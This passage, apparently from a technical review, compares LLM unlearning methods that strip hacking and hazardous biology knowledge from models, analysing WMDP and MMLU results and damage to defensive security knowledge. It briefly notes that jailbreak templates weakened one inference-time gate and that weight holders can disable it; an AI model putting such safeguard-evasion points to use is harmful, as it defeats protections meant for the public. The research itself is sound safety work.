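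The MMLU average gives better evidence that RMU did less damage overall. Yi-34B lost 3.9 points with CUT and 2.0 with RMU, and the standard error of an average over some 14,000 questions is only about 0.4 points. But Yi-34B's computer security score fell from 84% to 46% under both methods. Zephyr-7B's final score in that subject was 50% with CUT and 45% with RMU, again too close to tell the methods apart. Replacing the novice directions with a random one made the method simpler and preserved more general knowledge, but there is no sign that it protected knowledge of defensive security.

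### Which removal caused the damage

Li and colleagues report scores for every method only after removing both biology and hacking knowledge from the same model. Calculating how far computer security fell for each point lost in cybersecurity therefore requires assuming that removing hacking knowledge caused all of the loss in computer security.

The cyber forget set probably caused most of the loss in computer security. Neither forget set was meant to cover chemical weapons, so the chemistry part of WMDP gives some idea of how far damage spreads into a field that nobody targeted. With CUT, Zephyr-7B's chemistry score fell from 44.2% to 40.5% and Yi-34B's from 54.4% to 50.2%. Chance could explain much of a four-point change on about 400 questions. Biology is much closer to chemistry than to computer security, so I would expect the biology text to harm computer security even less. A loss of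 20 or 38 points in computer security is therefore hard to explain as damage from the biology text.

Still, the two removals might interact. Each one moves activations away from their original values, and the model might be able to process a passage after either change but not after both. Because Li and colleagues removed both subjects together, they also used a single retain-loss weight and a single training length for both. A gentler setting for hacking alone might have preserved more computer security knowledge at the same WMDP-Cyber score.

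To settle most of this, researchers could remove only hacking knowledge from one copy of the model and only hazardous biology from another, then test both copies on computer security and virology. Zhu and colleagues later removed the two subjects separately, with RMU among their methods. But the related subjects they reported for biology were college biology and college medicine, so their results cannot replace the missing comparison with virology.

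## Whether later methods separate hacking from general computing better

Some methods from 2025 and 2026 lower the WMDP-Cyber score about as much as RMU does, while lowering the MMLU average slightly less. It is much less clear whether they preserve knowledge of introductory computer security, the subject in which RMU did most of its damage, because most papers on these methods don't report scores for it.

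### Damage to ordinary computing text

Only Easley and Farquhar looked for damage close to the target. They argue in *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment* that a general test such as MMLU is too blunt, because the harmless knowledge most at risk is the knowledge nearest to what the method removes. A model that lost its hacking knowledge by becoming bad at all computing would be of little use. They therefore measured damage on questions and answers about general computing, which they generated from Li and colleagues' unused computing retain set.

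Their method, LIRA, tries to make a hacking question look like an ordinary computing question to the later layers of the model. A separate network, the classifier, reads the model's activations for a question and estimates the probability that the question belongs to the forget set. Training then adjusts some of the middle layers to minimise

$$\lambda_s\,\mathbb{E}_{m}\big[c(g_\theta(m))\big] + \lambda_r\,\mathbb{E}_{b}\big[\mathrm{KL}\big(f_0(b)\,\Vert\,f_\theta(b)\big)\big]$$

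Here *m* is a hacking question, *g_θ*(*m*) is the activations it produces and *c* is the classifier's estimate. The second term uses the KL divergence to compare the predictions of the original model *f*₀ and the trained model *f_θ* on harmless text *b*. It is zero when the predictions agree. After each round, the classifier learns to recognise the altered activations and the layers change again.

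Easley and Farquhar compared LIRA with RMU and with gradient difference, which trains a model to predict the retain set well and the forget set badly. The table gives the change in each measure. The loss here covers only the correct answer's tokens, so a rise means the model has become worse at producing that answer.

| Model and method | WMDP-Cyber, points | Loss on hacking answers | Loss on computing answers | MMLU average, points |
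|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B, LIRA | −21.2 | +5.4 | 0.0 | +0.1 |
| Gemma 2 9B, RMU | −24.0 | +1.7 | 0.0 | +0.1 |
| Gemma 2 9B, gradient difference | −1.1 | +35.5 | +1.9 | +0.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, LIRA | −22.2 | +10.5 | 0.0 | +3.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, RMU | −18.7 | +1.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, gradient difference | −1.4 | +5.2 | +1.1 | −1.8 |

Gradient difference on Gemma raised the MMLU average by 0.9 points but also raised the loss on computing answers by 1.9, so the MMLU average alone would not have revealed the harm. If the loss uses natural logarithms, as is usual, the model's typical probability for each correct token fell to about a seventh of its former value.

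By the same test, however, LIRA was no better than RMU. Neither method measurably harmed general computing on either model, and RMU lowered Gemma's WMDP-Cyber score slightly more than LIRA did. Easley and Farquhar prefer LIRA because it raised the loss on hacking answers more and because RMU's output often became nonsense. The higher loss is weak evidence of deeper forgetting, because gradient difference raised it by 35.5 on Gemma, yet the model still answered the multiple-choice questions almost as well as before.

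RMU had a loss of 0.0 here, although it lowered every model's score by 20 or more points in Li and colleagues' computer security tests. The two tests cover different knowledge, since the computing retain set was not chosen to cover defensive security. The test answers here were also a random sample from the same pool as the training text, so a loss of 0.0 means that each method preserved the kind of material it was trained to preserve, and a model could still have lost the knowledge needed to analyse malware.

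LIRA's final WMDP-Cyber score also calls for caution. LIRA lowered Gemma's accuracy from 58% to 37%, at the upper end of the range that Easley and Farquhar consider ideal after allowing for harmless questions. But their settings end a LIRA run when accuracy drops below 38%. Because the researchers chose that stopping point, the score isn't evidence that LIRA finds the boundary between hazardous and harmless questions. It does show that LIRA can lower accuracy that far without harming performance on general computing text.

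### Shielding the retain set during training

Other researchers have tried to stop the two goals of unlearning from working against each other. At every training step, the forget loss and the retain loss each give a gradient, which says how to change every weight. Adding the two gradients can leave a weight moving in a direction that harms retention. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling LLM Unlearning as an Asymmetric Two-Task Learning Problem*, give retention priority. Their rule, SAGO, treats each weight separately:

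$$g_i = \begin{cases} \gamma f_i & \text{if } f_i r_i \ge 0 \\ \alpha r_i & \text{if } f_i r_i < 0 \end{cases}$$

where *f_i* and *r_i* are the forget and retain gradients for weight *i*, and γ and α set their strengths. Suppose both strengths are 1, the forget gradient for some weight is 3 and the retain gradient is −1. Plain addition gives 2, which works against retention, whereas SAGO uses −1. If the retain gradient were +1, there would be no conflict and SAGO would use 3.

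On Zephyr-7B, gradient difference alone lowered WMDP-Cyber from 44.4% to 24.7% and the MMLU average from 59.8% to 55.6%. With SAGO added, the cyber score fell to 26.2% and the MMLU average only to 59.7%. In the same experiments, RMU lowered the cyber score to 27.7% and the MMLU average to 57.8%. Among the later methods that achieved a near-complete drop in the hacking score on this model, gradient difference with SAGO caused the smallest loss of general knowledge.

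SAGO protects whatever the retain set contains, though, and here that was Wikitext. Xiao and colleagues also measured the conflict between the forget and retain gradients while the model was losing its hacking knowledge, and found an average cosine similarity between −0.35 and −0.52, depending on the method. Some conflict would arise with any forget set, because making a model worse at predicting one kind of English prose tends to make it worse at predicting another, so these figures don't measure only how entangled hacking is with general knowledge. The researchers note that the forget gradient may carry general language ability. They give no matching figures for biology.

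A stricter way to protect the retain set is to allow only changes that hardly affect it. In *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) add a square matrix, called an adapter, after the MLP in several middle layers. The adapter initially leaves activations unchanged. They then run the retain set through the model, find the directions in which its activations stay close to zero, and let the adapter change only along those directions. Within that limit, they push the activations of hacking text towards the opposite of activations that would reinforce the original text.

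The algebra makes the cost of this protection unusually plain. Let *N* be the matrix that keeps only the permitted directions, let *H_F* hold the activations of the forget set, and let *E* be the change to the adapter. Because *E* can use only the permitted directions, its effect on the forget set is

$$E H_F = E N H_F$$

If *N H_F* is zero, no permitted change can affect the hacking text. Protecting encyclopedia articles probably leaves many directions free. Protecting guides to patching software would leave fewer, because their activations should overlap more with those of attack guides. The method would then protect defensive knowledge by removing less knowledge about attacks.

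In practice, the method fell far short of fully protecting even general knowledge. On Zephyr-7B, it lowered the WMDP-Cyber score from 44.5% to 33.8%, leaving almost half of the above-chance score, while the MMLU average fell from 60.8% to 48.7%. A version with fewer adjustable parameters did slightly better on every measure. The method did less harm to Phi-1.5, a smaller model, whose MMLU average fell from 43.9% to 41.6%, but Phi-1.5 had started only eight points above chance on WMDP-Cyber.

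Wang and colleagues report that their method beats RMU, but their RMU scores are questionable. They report that RMU lowered Zephyr-7B's MMLU accuracy by 18 points, while Li and colleagues measured a drop of one point. For Yi-34B, their RMU scores in cybersecurity and on MMLU match those Li and colleagues published, but their biology score is 51.2% instead of 30.7%. If the published figure is right, RMU removed far more biology knowledge than the new method, which left Yi-34B at 45.2%. In cybersecurity, the new method did only slightly better than RMU on that model, lowering the score to 27.4% rather than 29.0% and keeping the MMLU average 0.4 points higher.

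### Pushing hacking text away from other text

If entanglement causes collateral damage, it should help to pull the two kinds of knowledge apart inside the model before or during removal. Tang and Khanna (2026), in *Contrastive Representation Shaping for LLM Unlearning*, add a term for this to existing unlearning methods. For each forget passage, they make a second version by paraphrasing it or by randomly switching off parts of its activations. With *s* as cosine similarity and τ as a scaling constant, the basic form of the new term is

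$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\frac{s(a,p) - s(a,n)}{\tau}\right)$$

where *a* is the activation of the forget passage, *p* that of its second version, *n* that of a retain passage, and σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The term shrinks as the forget passage becomes more similar to its own variant than to retained text.

Tang and Khanna tested the addition with five methods on Zephyr-7B, removing only hacking knowledge. Before removal, the model scored 44.0% on WMDP-Cyber and 58.1% on MMLU.

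| Base method | WMDP-Cyber, alone | WMDP-Cyber, with the term | MMLU, alone | MMLU, with the term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GradDiff (gradient difference) | 26.2% | 26.8% | 48.6% | 53.0% |
| SimNPO | 28.9% | 26.0% | 52.6% | 52.2% |
| NPO | 33.1% | 31.8% | 53.1% | 53.7% |
| PDU | 36.6% | 35.5% | 57.2% | 55.6% |
| UNDIAL | 36.5% | 36.3% | 53.8% | 54.0% |

Gradient difference improved most clearly, keeping 4.4 more points of MMLU accuracy with nearly the same forgetting. The other changes are small or mixed. The term made PDU forget slightly more but lowered its MMLU accuracy by 1.6 points, although Tang and Khanna describe that result as an improvement on both measures. They also halved the weight on retention when they added the term to NPO, so the term may not account for all of NPO's change.

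None of the ten combinations did as well as RMU's published result of 28.2% on WMDP-Cyber and 57.1% on MMLU. Tang and Khanna's summary score understates the gap, at 0.674 for the best combination and 0.677 for RMU. The score is the harmonic mean of the share of above-chance hacking accuracy removed and the raw MMLU accuracy. A model reduced to guessing on everything would still score 0.40, so the best combination's six-point loss on MMLU hardly affects its score.

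Their best evidence that separation helps comes from a different task, in which a model forgets invented authors. In one experiment, they first trained a model only to separate its representations of the two kinds of text while preserving the retain set, then applied SimNPO unchanged. The combined score was 0.771, against 0.734 for SimNPO alone with the same total amount of training. NPO improved from 0.654 to 0.704. Separating representations first can therefore make later removal easier. Invented biographies are an easy case, however, because few of their facts matter for anything else the model knows. Hacking knowledge is harder to isolate because defenders need much of what attackers know.

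### Deciding question by question

A method can also leave the model's weights unchanged and intervene only when a question appears to concern the forbidden subject. GUARD-IT, described in *Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection* (Turani, Parraga and colleagues, 2026), sorts the forget set into clusters of similar documents and stores each cluster's average activation at one early layer. A small separate language model then compares each incoming question with the clusters. If no cluster is similar enough, the original model answers as usual. Otherwise, GUARD-IT takes the average activation of the similar clusters, removes the part it shares with the retain set, and turns the model's activations away from the remainder without changing their length.

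On Zephyr-7B, this lowered the WMDP-Cyber score from 43.1% to 26.5%, while the MMLU average fell from 58.9% to 58.1%. Both results are slightly better than those Turani and colleagues give for RMU, which scored 28.2% on WMDP-Cyber and 57.5% on MMLU.

Questions that don't trigger the gate go through the original model, so their answers should stay the same, and the whole loss of 0.85 points must come from questions that did trigger it. On a test of about 14,000 questions, 0.85 points is about 119 additional wrong answers, if the average weights all questions equally. If accuracy in computer security fell to chance, that would account for only about 40 of them. Most of the loss must be in other subjects, so questions well outside security were triggering the gate.

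The gate worked better on the task with invented authors, where it opened for 86% of the questions about authors to be forgotten and only 1% of unrelated inputs. Wrapping the forget questions in seven common jailbreak templates lowered the first figure to 74%. Security questions are harder to separate, because the comparison model places texts on the same topic close together whatever their wording. A question about exploiting a buffer overflow and a question about repairing one share a topic, so a similarity threshold that catches the first will often catch the second, and the rotation will then disrupt both. Turani and colleagues list among their assumptions that inputs to be forgotten can be separated from others in this way.

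GUARD-IT's protection is also weaker, because the knowledge stays in the weights and anyone with the model files can switch the method off. Turani and colleagues intend it for models that users reach only through a company's servers.

### Harmless questions beside hazardous text

Dang and colleagues found that a single term from the forget set can make an RMU model fail a harmless question. A defender's prompt may contain much more text of that kind, such as a suspicious script pasted before an ordinary question about a programming language.

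In *RA²*, Ling, Xiao and colleagues (2026) call the ability to cope with such prompts "forget-adjacent utility". They scored models only on harmless questions, asked first alone and then with added text in three tests. In the first test, they inserted content related to the removed subject into an MMLU question. In the second, they put a WMDP example before the question. In the third, they put a short biology-related cue before it and compared a harmless cue with one close to the removed subject. They tested RMU, their own RA², and RMU-LAT, a version of RMU that also trains against disturbances to the model's activations.

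| Accuracy on harmless questions | RMU | RMU-LAT | RA² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary MMLU | 56.4% | 57.5% | 56.6% |
| With forget-related content inserted | 51.5% | 46.5% | 55.7% |
| After a WMDP example | 29.4% | 24.6% | 43.0% |
| After a cue close to hazardous biology | 50.0% | 42.2% | 56.2% |

The three methods score within about a point of each other on ordinary MMLU, but these averages don't show the effect of putting a WMDP example before a question. After such an example, RMU was barely above chance on questions it could otherwise answer, and RMU-LAT was at chance.

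RA² does better because it moves the activations of hazardous text towards values that the later layers can use, whereas RMU moves them towards a random point that those layers have never had to process. RA² stores typical activations from the retain set, called anchors, and moves each hazardous token's activation towards a weighted average of the nearest ones. LIRA similarly tries to make hazardous input look ordinary. However, RA² still lost 13.6 points after a WMDP example.

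These results are only indirect evidence about hacking, because the comparison doesn't separate hacking from biology and the test with cues covers only biology. The tests also measure a different kind of harm from the one Li and colleagues found in computer security. A model could pass all three tests with no knowledge of security, because the harmless questions can come from any MMLU subject.

### What each study used to detect damage

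The next table compares the five studies that report separate hacking scores, with one result from each. The LIRA result is for Gemma 2 9B, and the others are for Zephyr-7B. The result from Xiao and colleagues uses gradient difference with SAGO, and the one from Tang and Khanna uses SimNPO with the added term.

| Study | WMDP-Cyber | WMDP-Bio | MMLU average | Further test of damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
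| Easley and Farquhar | 58% → 37% | Not tested | Up 0.1 points | Loss on general computing answers |
| Xiao and colleagues | 44.4% → 26.2% | 64.4% → 26.0%, separate run | 59.8% → 59.7% after cyber, 54.1% after biology | None |
| Turani and colleagues | 43.1% → 26.5% | Not tested | 58.9% → 58.1% | None |
| Tang and Khanna | 44.0% → 26.0% | Not tested | 58.1% → 52.2% | None |
| Wang and colleagues | 44.5% → 33.8% | 64.5% → 37.0% | 60.8% → 48.7%, one figure for both | None |

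None of the five papers reports a separate score for computer security or college computer science. Four use only the MMLU average to detect damage from removing hacking knowledge, and the fifth adds a test on computing text. Wang and colleagues write that their MMLU measure focuses on topics similar to biosecurity and cybersecurity, but they publish a single figure, which for Yi-34B matches the average over the whole test.

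This gap is odd, because a team that runs all of MMLU already has the answers to the computer security questions and could report that score in one more column. Zhu and colleagues reported it when they compared forget sets, and it varied widely on the same model even when hacking scores were similarly low. The five methods here could differ as much without anyone having noticed.

Three of the final hacking scores in the table are between 26.0% and 26.5%, below the floor of about 28% that the harmless questions in WMDP-Cyber imply for Zephyr-7B. Sampling error could explain each difference, but all three teams treat a lower score as better down to 25%.

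### Biology and cybersecurity under the same method

Only Xiao and colleagues removed cybersecurity and biology knowledge in separate runs and reported general damage after each. Their results go against the expectation that removing hacking knowledge does more general damage. The table shows some of their results for Zephyr-7B, which scored 44.4% in cybersecurity, 64.4% in biology and 59.8% on MMLU before removal. PCGrad, an older method for resolving conflicts between gradients, removes the part of the forget gradient that opposes the retain gradient. GRU does something similar, and BLUR gives priority to forgetting.

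| Method | WMDP-Cyber | MMLU after removing hacking | WMDP-Bio | MMLU after removing biology |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 27.7% | 57.8% | 28.0% | 50.1% |
| RMU with BLUR | 25.6% | 55.6% | 27.6% | 53.5% |
| NPO with GRU | 25.2% | 55.6% | 26.2% | 42.1% |
| Gradient difference | 24.7% | 55.6% | 24.7% | 25.1% |
| Gradient difference with PCGrad | 27.0% | 58.5% | 24.5% | 53.0% |
| Gradient difference with SAGO | 26.2% | 59.7% | 26.0% | 54.1% |
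| NPO with SAGO | 29.6% | 58.5% | 30.0% | 56.0% |
| SimNPO with SAGO | 29.1% | 58.3% | 28.2% | 57.4% |

Removing biology lowered the MMLU average more than removing hacking knowledge did in all 16 configurations that Xiao and colleagues report, including the eight not shown. With gradient difference alone, the model that lost biology scored no better than guessing on MMLU as a whole, while the model that lost hacking knowledge kept most of its accuracy. Less complete forgetting of hacking knowledge doesn't explain the pattern, because with GRU and with BLUR, the hacking run removed at least as large a share of the above-chance score on its target subject as the biology run did, yet lowered the MMLU average less.

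The composition of MMLU may explain much of the difference. Nine of its 57 subjects cover biology, medicine or nutrition and hold about 13% of the questions, while the four computing subjects hold about 3%. If a model that scored 60% in all of these subjects fell to chance in the biological ones, its average would drop by about 4.7 points. The same fall in the computing subjects would lower it by only 1.0. That gap is close to the one between the two SAGO runs with gradient difference, which lost 5.7 and 0.1 points. With so few computing questions, the average can hardly show whether removing hacking knowledge damages other computing knowledge. The mix of subjects can't explain the whole difference, since some biology runs lost 20 points or more and must have harmed unrelated subjects as well.

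Tuning may also have affected the results. RMU's biology run left an MMLU average of 50.1%, whereas Li and colleagues removed biology and cybersecurity knowledge together and kept 57.1%, with only slightly less forgetting in biology. A gentler setting could evidently have preserved more. Xiao and colleagues tuned their methods to reach similar levels of forgetting before comparing them. This makes comparisons between methods fairer but doesn't ensure that biology and cybersecurity were equally well tuned.

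The starting scores matter here too, since the biology runs had about twice as many points to remove. Per WMDP point removed, the biology runs lost more MMLU points in nine of the 16 configurations, and the cybersecurity runs lost more in seven. For example, SimNPO with SAGO lost 2.4 MMLU points in the biology run and 1.5 in the cybersecurity run, but the cybersecurity run lost about 50% more per WMDP point removed. The raw averages therefore show the reverse of the expected gap, but there is no consistent gap after adjusting for the points removed.

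Wang and colleagues tested the removal of both biology and cybersecurity knowledge but give one MMLU score for the two together, so the damage to general knowledge cannot be attributed to either. On Zephyr-7B, their method removed 55% of the above-chance score in cybersecurity and 70% in biology, which suggests that hacking knowledge was harder to remove. On Phi-1.5, however, it removed more in cybersecurity (60%) than in biology (45%). Their Llama 3 8B results cannot be used for this comparison because the starting scores, 47.2% in biology and 70.8% in cybersecurity, appear to be swapped. Xu and colleagues measured almost exactly the reverse on that model.

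The other three studies in the table removed only hacking knowledge, and RA²'s comparison doesn't report hacking and biology separately. So none of these later results shows that removing hacking knowledge does more general damage than removing hazardous biology. The later studies also don't explain the losses in computer security that Li and colleagues found, or test for them under the newer methods, including SAGO, which came closest to removing hacking knowledge without lowering the average.

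## Why attack knowledge is hard to separate from defensive and general knowledge

RMU damaged knowledge of computer security far more than knowledge of college computer science, and there are several possible reasons. Attack and defence may depend on the same facts, or on different facts that the model processes in similar ways. Or the method may react to hacking vocabulary wherever it appears. A better method could fix either of the last two problems, but if attack and defence depend on the same facts, no method can delete those facts for attackers and keep them for defenders.

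### Facts that serve both sides

Several of the search phrases used to collect the cyber forget set name techniques that both attackers and defenders use. Network tunnelling wraps one kind of network traffic inside another. Attackers use it to get stolen data past a firewall, and companies use it to give staff at home a private connection to the office. Service enumeration lists the programs on a machine that accept outside connections. Attackers use the list to find a program with a known flaw, and administrators use it to find programs to switch off.

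Li and colleagues give the example of anomaly detection, which flags activity that differs from a system's normal use. Knowledge of it can help a power company notice an intruder, or help the intruder blend in with normal use. Because of such cases, they think biology may be a better target for unlearning, since it has areas of knowledge that are mainly useful for attacks.

Removing attack knowledge can sometimes leave defensive and general knowledge intact, even when they share facts. An attack question usually requires several pieces of knowledge, and a model that loses any one of them may fail. For example, a question about the Empire toolkit might require knowing how computers open network connections and which Empire command does it. Removing only the knowledge of the command would be enough to make the model fail, without damaging its knowledge of networking. Removal is therefore certain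 to harm defenders only when they need everything the question requires. That is plausible for the code-reading exercises but less so for a toolkit's commands, although an analyst investigating an Empire break-in would need even those.

A method that brought WMDP-Cyber scores to chance without harming defensive knowledge of the same topics would be strong evidence against this explanation. With Zhu and colleagues' Keyword set, Mistral-7B fell to chance on WMDP-Cyber but kept most of its computer security score. Llama 3 did not show the same pattern, so these results weaken the explanation but do not refute it.

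### Biology has legitimate users too

Li and colleagues' claim that this knowledge is mainly offensive is convincing for the history of bioweapons programmes and for ways to get around the screening of DNA orders (part of a category with 135 questions). It is less convincing for virology, which also serves medicine. Dual-use virology and research on viral vectors, which are modified viruses that carry genes into cells, have 228 questions each and together make up 36% of WMDP-Bio.

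Li and colleagues acknowledge that viral vectors have significant benefits for treatments such as gene therapy. But they included the topic because they thought wide public access to this knowledge would bring little value and could do harm.

This second argument does favour biology as a target for unlearning. Far more people write software or run networks than engineer viruses, so a loss in computer security probably affects more users than an equal loss in virology. Making up for the loss by giving vetted specialists the original model would also be harder, because there would be many more of them to vet. This makes damage in cybersecurity more serious, but it doesn't make the knowledge harder to separate.

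After RMU, virology lost a larger share of its above-chance accuracy than computer security on all three models, so these results don't show that biology is easier to separate either. The claim about offensive areas could still be right, because virology may be closer to the hazardous biology being removed than computer security is to the hacking knowledge being removed. Researchers could test the claim by removing only the history of bioweapons and measuring virology accuracy. If it fell as far as it did when RMU removed all hazardous biology, the claim would be wrong.

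### Removing law, economics and physics

Li and colleagues' side experiment with school subjects shows how much damage occurs when attack and defence are not involved at all. They picked subjects that seemed relatively separate from the rest of MMLU and built forget sets from freely licensed textbooks. The table adds physics to the law and economics results given earlier for Zephyr-7B, and its last two columns are calculated from the scores:

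| Removed subject | Accuracy | Related subject | Accuracy | Share of above-chance accuracy lost in related subject | Points lost there per point removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law | 56.7% → 27.8% | Jurisprudence | 71.3% → 37.0% | 74% | 1.2 |
| Physics | 38.8% → 27.0% | Mathematics | 34.6% → 29.2% | 56% | 0.5 |
| Economics | 60.2% → 27.3% | Econometrics | 45.6% → 41.2% | 21% | 0.1 |

On the same model, computer security lost 50% of its above-chance accuracy, with a drop of 1.3 points for each point removed from WMDP-Cyber. When law was removed instead, jurisprudence lost a larger share of its above-chance accuracy and nearly as many points per point removed. Removing a subject can therefore severely damage a closely related one outside cybersecurity too, even when no dual-use knowledge is involved. Jurisprudence is the theory of law, so a method that removes knowledge of law is likely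 to damage it as well.

Econometrics applies statistics to economic data, and a model can probably answer many of its questions from statistics alone, which may be why the econometrics score held up so well. In mathematics, Zephyr-7B started less than ten points above chance, so its 5.4-point fall erased more than half of that margin, but the fall could be partly luck. The 4.4-point fall in econometrics could be partly luck too.

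These results suggest that damage depends on how close two subjects are, whether or not either is dangerous. Three pairs of subjects on one small model can't establish that, and nobody matched the pairs for closeness, but they do provide a baseline for judging the argument from shared content. If dual use adds to the difficulty, removing hacking knowledge should damage computer security more than removing a harmless subject damages an equally close neighbour. The comparison with law shows no sign of this extra damage.

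### Shared features inside the model

Two facts can depend on many of the same internal mechanisms in a model even when knowing one doesn't require knowing the other. In *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning*, Filip Sondej and Yushi Yang calculated the weight changes that would make a small Llama model forget that Paris is the capital of France. The same changes would weaken its knowledge that Madrid is the capital of Spain 84% as much as its knowledge about Paris. For less closely related facts, the figure was around 8%.

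Their explanation is that much of each activation is common to many texts, so an update based on the whole activation affects all of them. The single-layer example given earlier for RMU shows why. There, a training step on a passage with input **a** shifted the output for another passage, with input **b**, in proportion to **a**ᵀ**b**. Suppose each input consists of a common part **s** and a part of its own at right angles to **s**, so that **a** = **s** + **a**′ and **b** = **s** + **b**′. Then

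$$\mathbf{a}^{\top}\mathbf{b} = \lVert\mathbf{s}\rVert^2 + \mathbf{a}'^{\top}\mathbf{b}'$$

CIR calculates the update from **a**′ alone, so the shift in the other passage depends only on **a**′ᵀ**b**′ and not on the common part.

CIR runs the forget text through the model and records the activations entering each MLP it trains and the gradients reaching that MLP's output. For each of these two sets of vectors, it computes the average and the principal components, which are the directions along which the vectors vary most. It removes the average and 24 components from the activations, and the average and 36 components from the gradients, then multiplies what remains to get the weight update. It recalculates the averages and components after every pass through the forget text because they drift as the model changes.

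The loss that drives the forgetting is

$$L = \frac{\max(0,\ \mathbf{o}\cdot\mathbf{o}_0)}{n^2}$$

where **o** is an MLP's current output, **o**₀ its original output and *n* the average length of the original outputs. The loss reaches zero once the new output is at right angles to the old one, so training has no reason to push further.

Sondej and Yang tested CIR on Llama 3.1 8B, using facts behind 144 biology and 203 cyber questions. GPT-4.1 wrote sentences stating each fact, and three sentences per question made up the forget set. After removal, Sondej and Yang retrained the model on some of the facts and tested it on others to see whether the lost knowledge came back.

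Their most informative comparison concerns cybersecurity. They took circuit breaking, an older method that turns hazardous activations away from their original direction, and ran it with and without CIR on the same layers. Every run had to stop once the model's loss on Wikipedia text had risen by 0.5%. The table shows WMDP-Cyber accuracy after retraining:

| Layers changed | Circuit breaking | Circuit breaking with CIR |
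|---|---|---|
| 0–6 | 55.2% | 51.0% |
| 6–12 | 57.2% | 43.7% |
| 12–18 | 57.3% | 52.3% |
| 18–24 | 56.5% | 52.9% |
| 24–30 | 57.0% | 51.4% |

Within the same limit on general damage, using CIR to remove the common components lowered the score by a further 4 to 14 points. This is good evidence that shared features cause part of the damage done by removing hacking facts.

The main comparison covers both fields and uses a stricter limit of 0.1%. Under that limit, the older methods lowered accuracy by one point at most, so Sondej and Yang allowed them 3%. Even then, they report that CIR lowered accuracy after retraining 80 times as much as the best older method in biology and 30 times as much in cybersecurity. These multiples are a poor guide to which field is easier, because they are large only where the older methods had almost no effect. When Sondej and Yang left out training on a retain set,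 CIR's final scores were 51% in biology and 41% in cybersecurity. We can't rank the fields from those scores either, because a ranking also depends on how much the model knew at the start.

Some of the hacking knowledge that seemed to return after retraining may have been guesswork, because a model that has forgotten a fact can still pick the most detailed answer. Sondej and Yang looked at 21 cyber questions on which retraining had raised accuracy. The correct answer was the longest option in about half of them, compared with only one in seven other questions. These are too few questions to settle the matter.

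CIR's success in cybersecurity was measured on only about a tenth of the WMDP-Cyber questions. The selection excluded questions that test a skill, questions with long answers, and questions the model could not already answer better than chance. It therefore leaves out most of the code-reading exercises, for which the argument from shared content is strongest. Sondej and Yang also used damage on Wikipedia text to decide when to stop each run, and they report no score for computer security.

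That missing score matters because CIR can protect the second passage only if its details differ from those of the first. Suppose, with invented numbers, that **a** and **b** have length 1 and the common part accounts for 0.8 of the squared length of each. For two unrelated facts, **a**′ᵀ**b**′ might be 0.02. An ordinary update would then move the second passage 82% as far as the first, and CIR would cut this to 10%. A guide to exploiting a flaw and a guide to repairing it also share their details, so **a**′ᵀ**b**′ might be 0.18. An ordinary update would then move the repair guide 98% as far as the exploit guide, and CIR would cut this only to 90%.

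Researchers could therefore tell the two explanations apart by removing hacking facts with CIR and then asking the model defensive questions about the same flaws. If it still answered well, shared features were the main problem; if not, attack and defence probably depend on the same content.

In the entanglement experiment by Wybitul and colleagues, less entangled models again suffered less damage on the topics closest to biology under two of the three removal methods, but the results for RMU were less clear. The causal evidence is therefore weakest for RMU, the method that caused the damage in computer security that most needs explaining.

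### How much attack and defence overlap in each field

Entanglement can explain a difference between cybersecurity and biology only if the model represents attack and defence more similarly in cybersecurity. The published comparisons mostly cover the words in the datasets rather than the model's representations. Dang and colleagues found that the cyber forget and retain sets share more words and word pairs than the biology sets do. *Feature-Selective Representation Misdirection for Machine Unlearning* (2025) repeats their figures and concludes that harmful and benign samples activate heavily overlapping regions of the model's representations.

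Shared words don't show that two passages produce similar activations. Passages that both mention "memory" and "server" can produce quite different activations, and paraphrases with few words in common may produce similar ones. Word overlap has also been a poor predictor of difficulty. Lee and colleagues had more trouble with the original texts in biology, where the overlap is smaller.

Li and colleagues tracked the length of Yi-34B's activations while using RMU to remove hazardous biology and cybersecurity knowledge from the model. After about 200 steps, the activations grew sharply on the forget sets but stayed close to their original length on the retain sets, which contain general biology and computing text. They had not trained the model on the retain sets during unlearning.

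The same model's computer security score fell by 38 points. The two results are compatible because the computing retain set was not built to cover defensive security, and because activations can change direction without changing length. The same measurement is missing for patching guides and incident reports.

None of these studies compares how a model represents attack and defence text in both fields. A researcher could do so with matched pairs of passages, such as one on exploiting a flaw and one on repairing it, or one on making a virus more virulent and one on treating the infection. The comparison should leave out the components of the representations that are common to all English text, since these would make every pair look similar. If the biology pairs were as similar as the cyber pairs, entanglement could not explain why one field fared worse. If the cyber pairs were more similar,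 researchers would still need an experiment like Wybitul and colleagues', with security articles in place of biology, to show that the similarity causes the damage.

### Telling the questions apart

A classifier offers a less direct measure of separability. Thaker, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Unlearning Benchmarks are Weak Measures of Progress*, trained one to distinguish WMDP questions from MMLU questions, as a way of screening what users ask. When they trained it on the forget and retain texts, it did no better than guessing on the exam questions, which look very different. They therefore trained it on half of the exam questions and tested it on the other half. The table compares the results with the scores for Zephyr-7B before and after RMU:

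| Test | Before | Classifier | RMU |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP-Bio | 63.7% | 31.7% | 31.2% |
| Virology | 52.4% | 49.4% | 25.9% |
| WMDP-Cyber | 44.0% | 39.8% | 28.2% |
| Computer security | 65% | 66% | 45% |
| All of MMLU | 58.1% | 54.1% | 57.1% |

In biology, the classifier worked about as well as RMU on the hazardous questions and lowered the virology score by only three points. Hazardous biology questions are evidently recognisable, even though RMU also lowered performance on introductory virology. In cybersecurity, the classifier removed only 22% of the above-chance score, which is the most direct evidence so far that hacking questions are harder than hazardous biology questions to tell from harmless ones.

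Another possible explanation is that the classifier could have blocked hundreds of cyber questions with little effect on the score, because blocking a question lowers the score only if the model would have answered it correctly. The exercises in reading code and packets look unlike most of MMLU, so they should be easy to catch, but Zephyr-7B may have been guessing on many of them anyway. The share of questions blocked in each field would show whether the classifier caught them.

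A classifier can also succeed for reasons unrelated to hazard. Thaker and colleagues examined another team's classifier, which seemed to sort the questions perfectly. It relied on the standard line above each question, which gives the subject and, in MMLU, often includes the word "college". Without that line, its accuracy fell to 37%, worse than guessing between the two groups.

### Questions that mix forgotten and retained material

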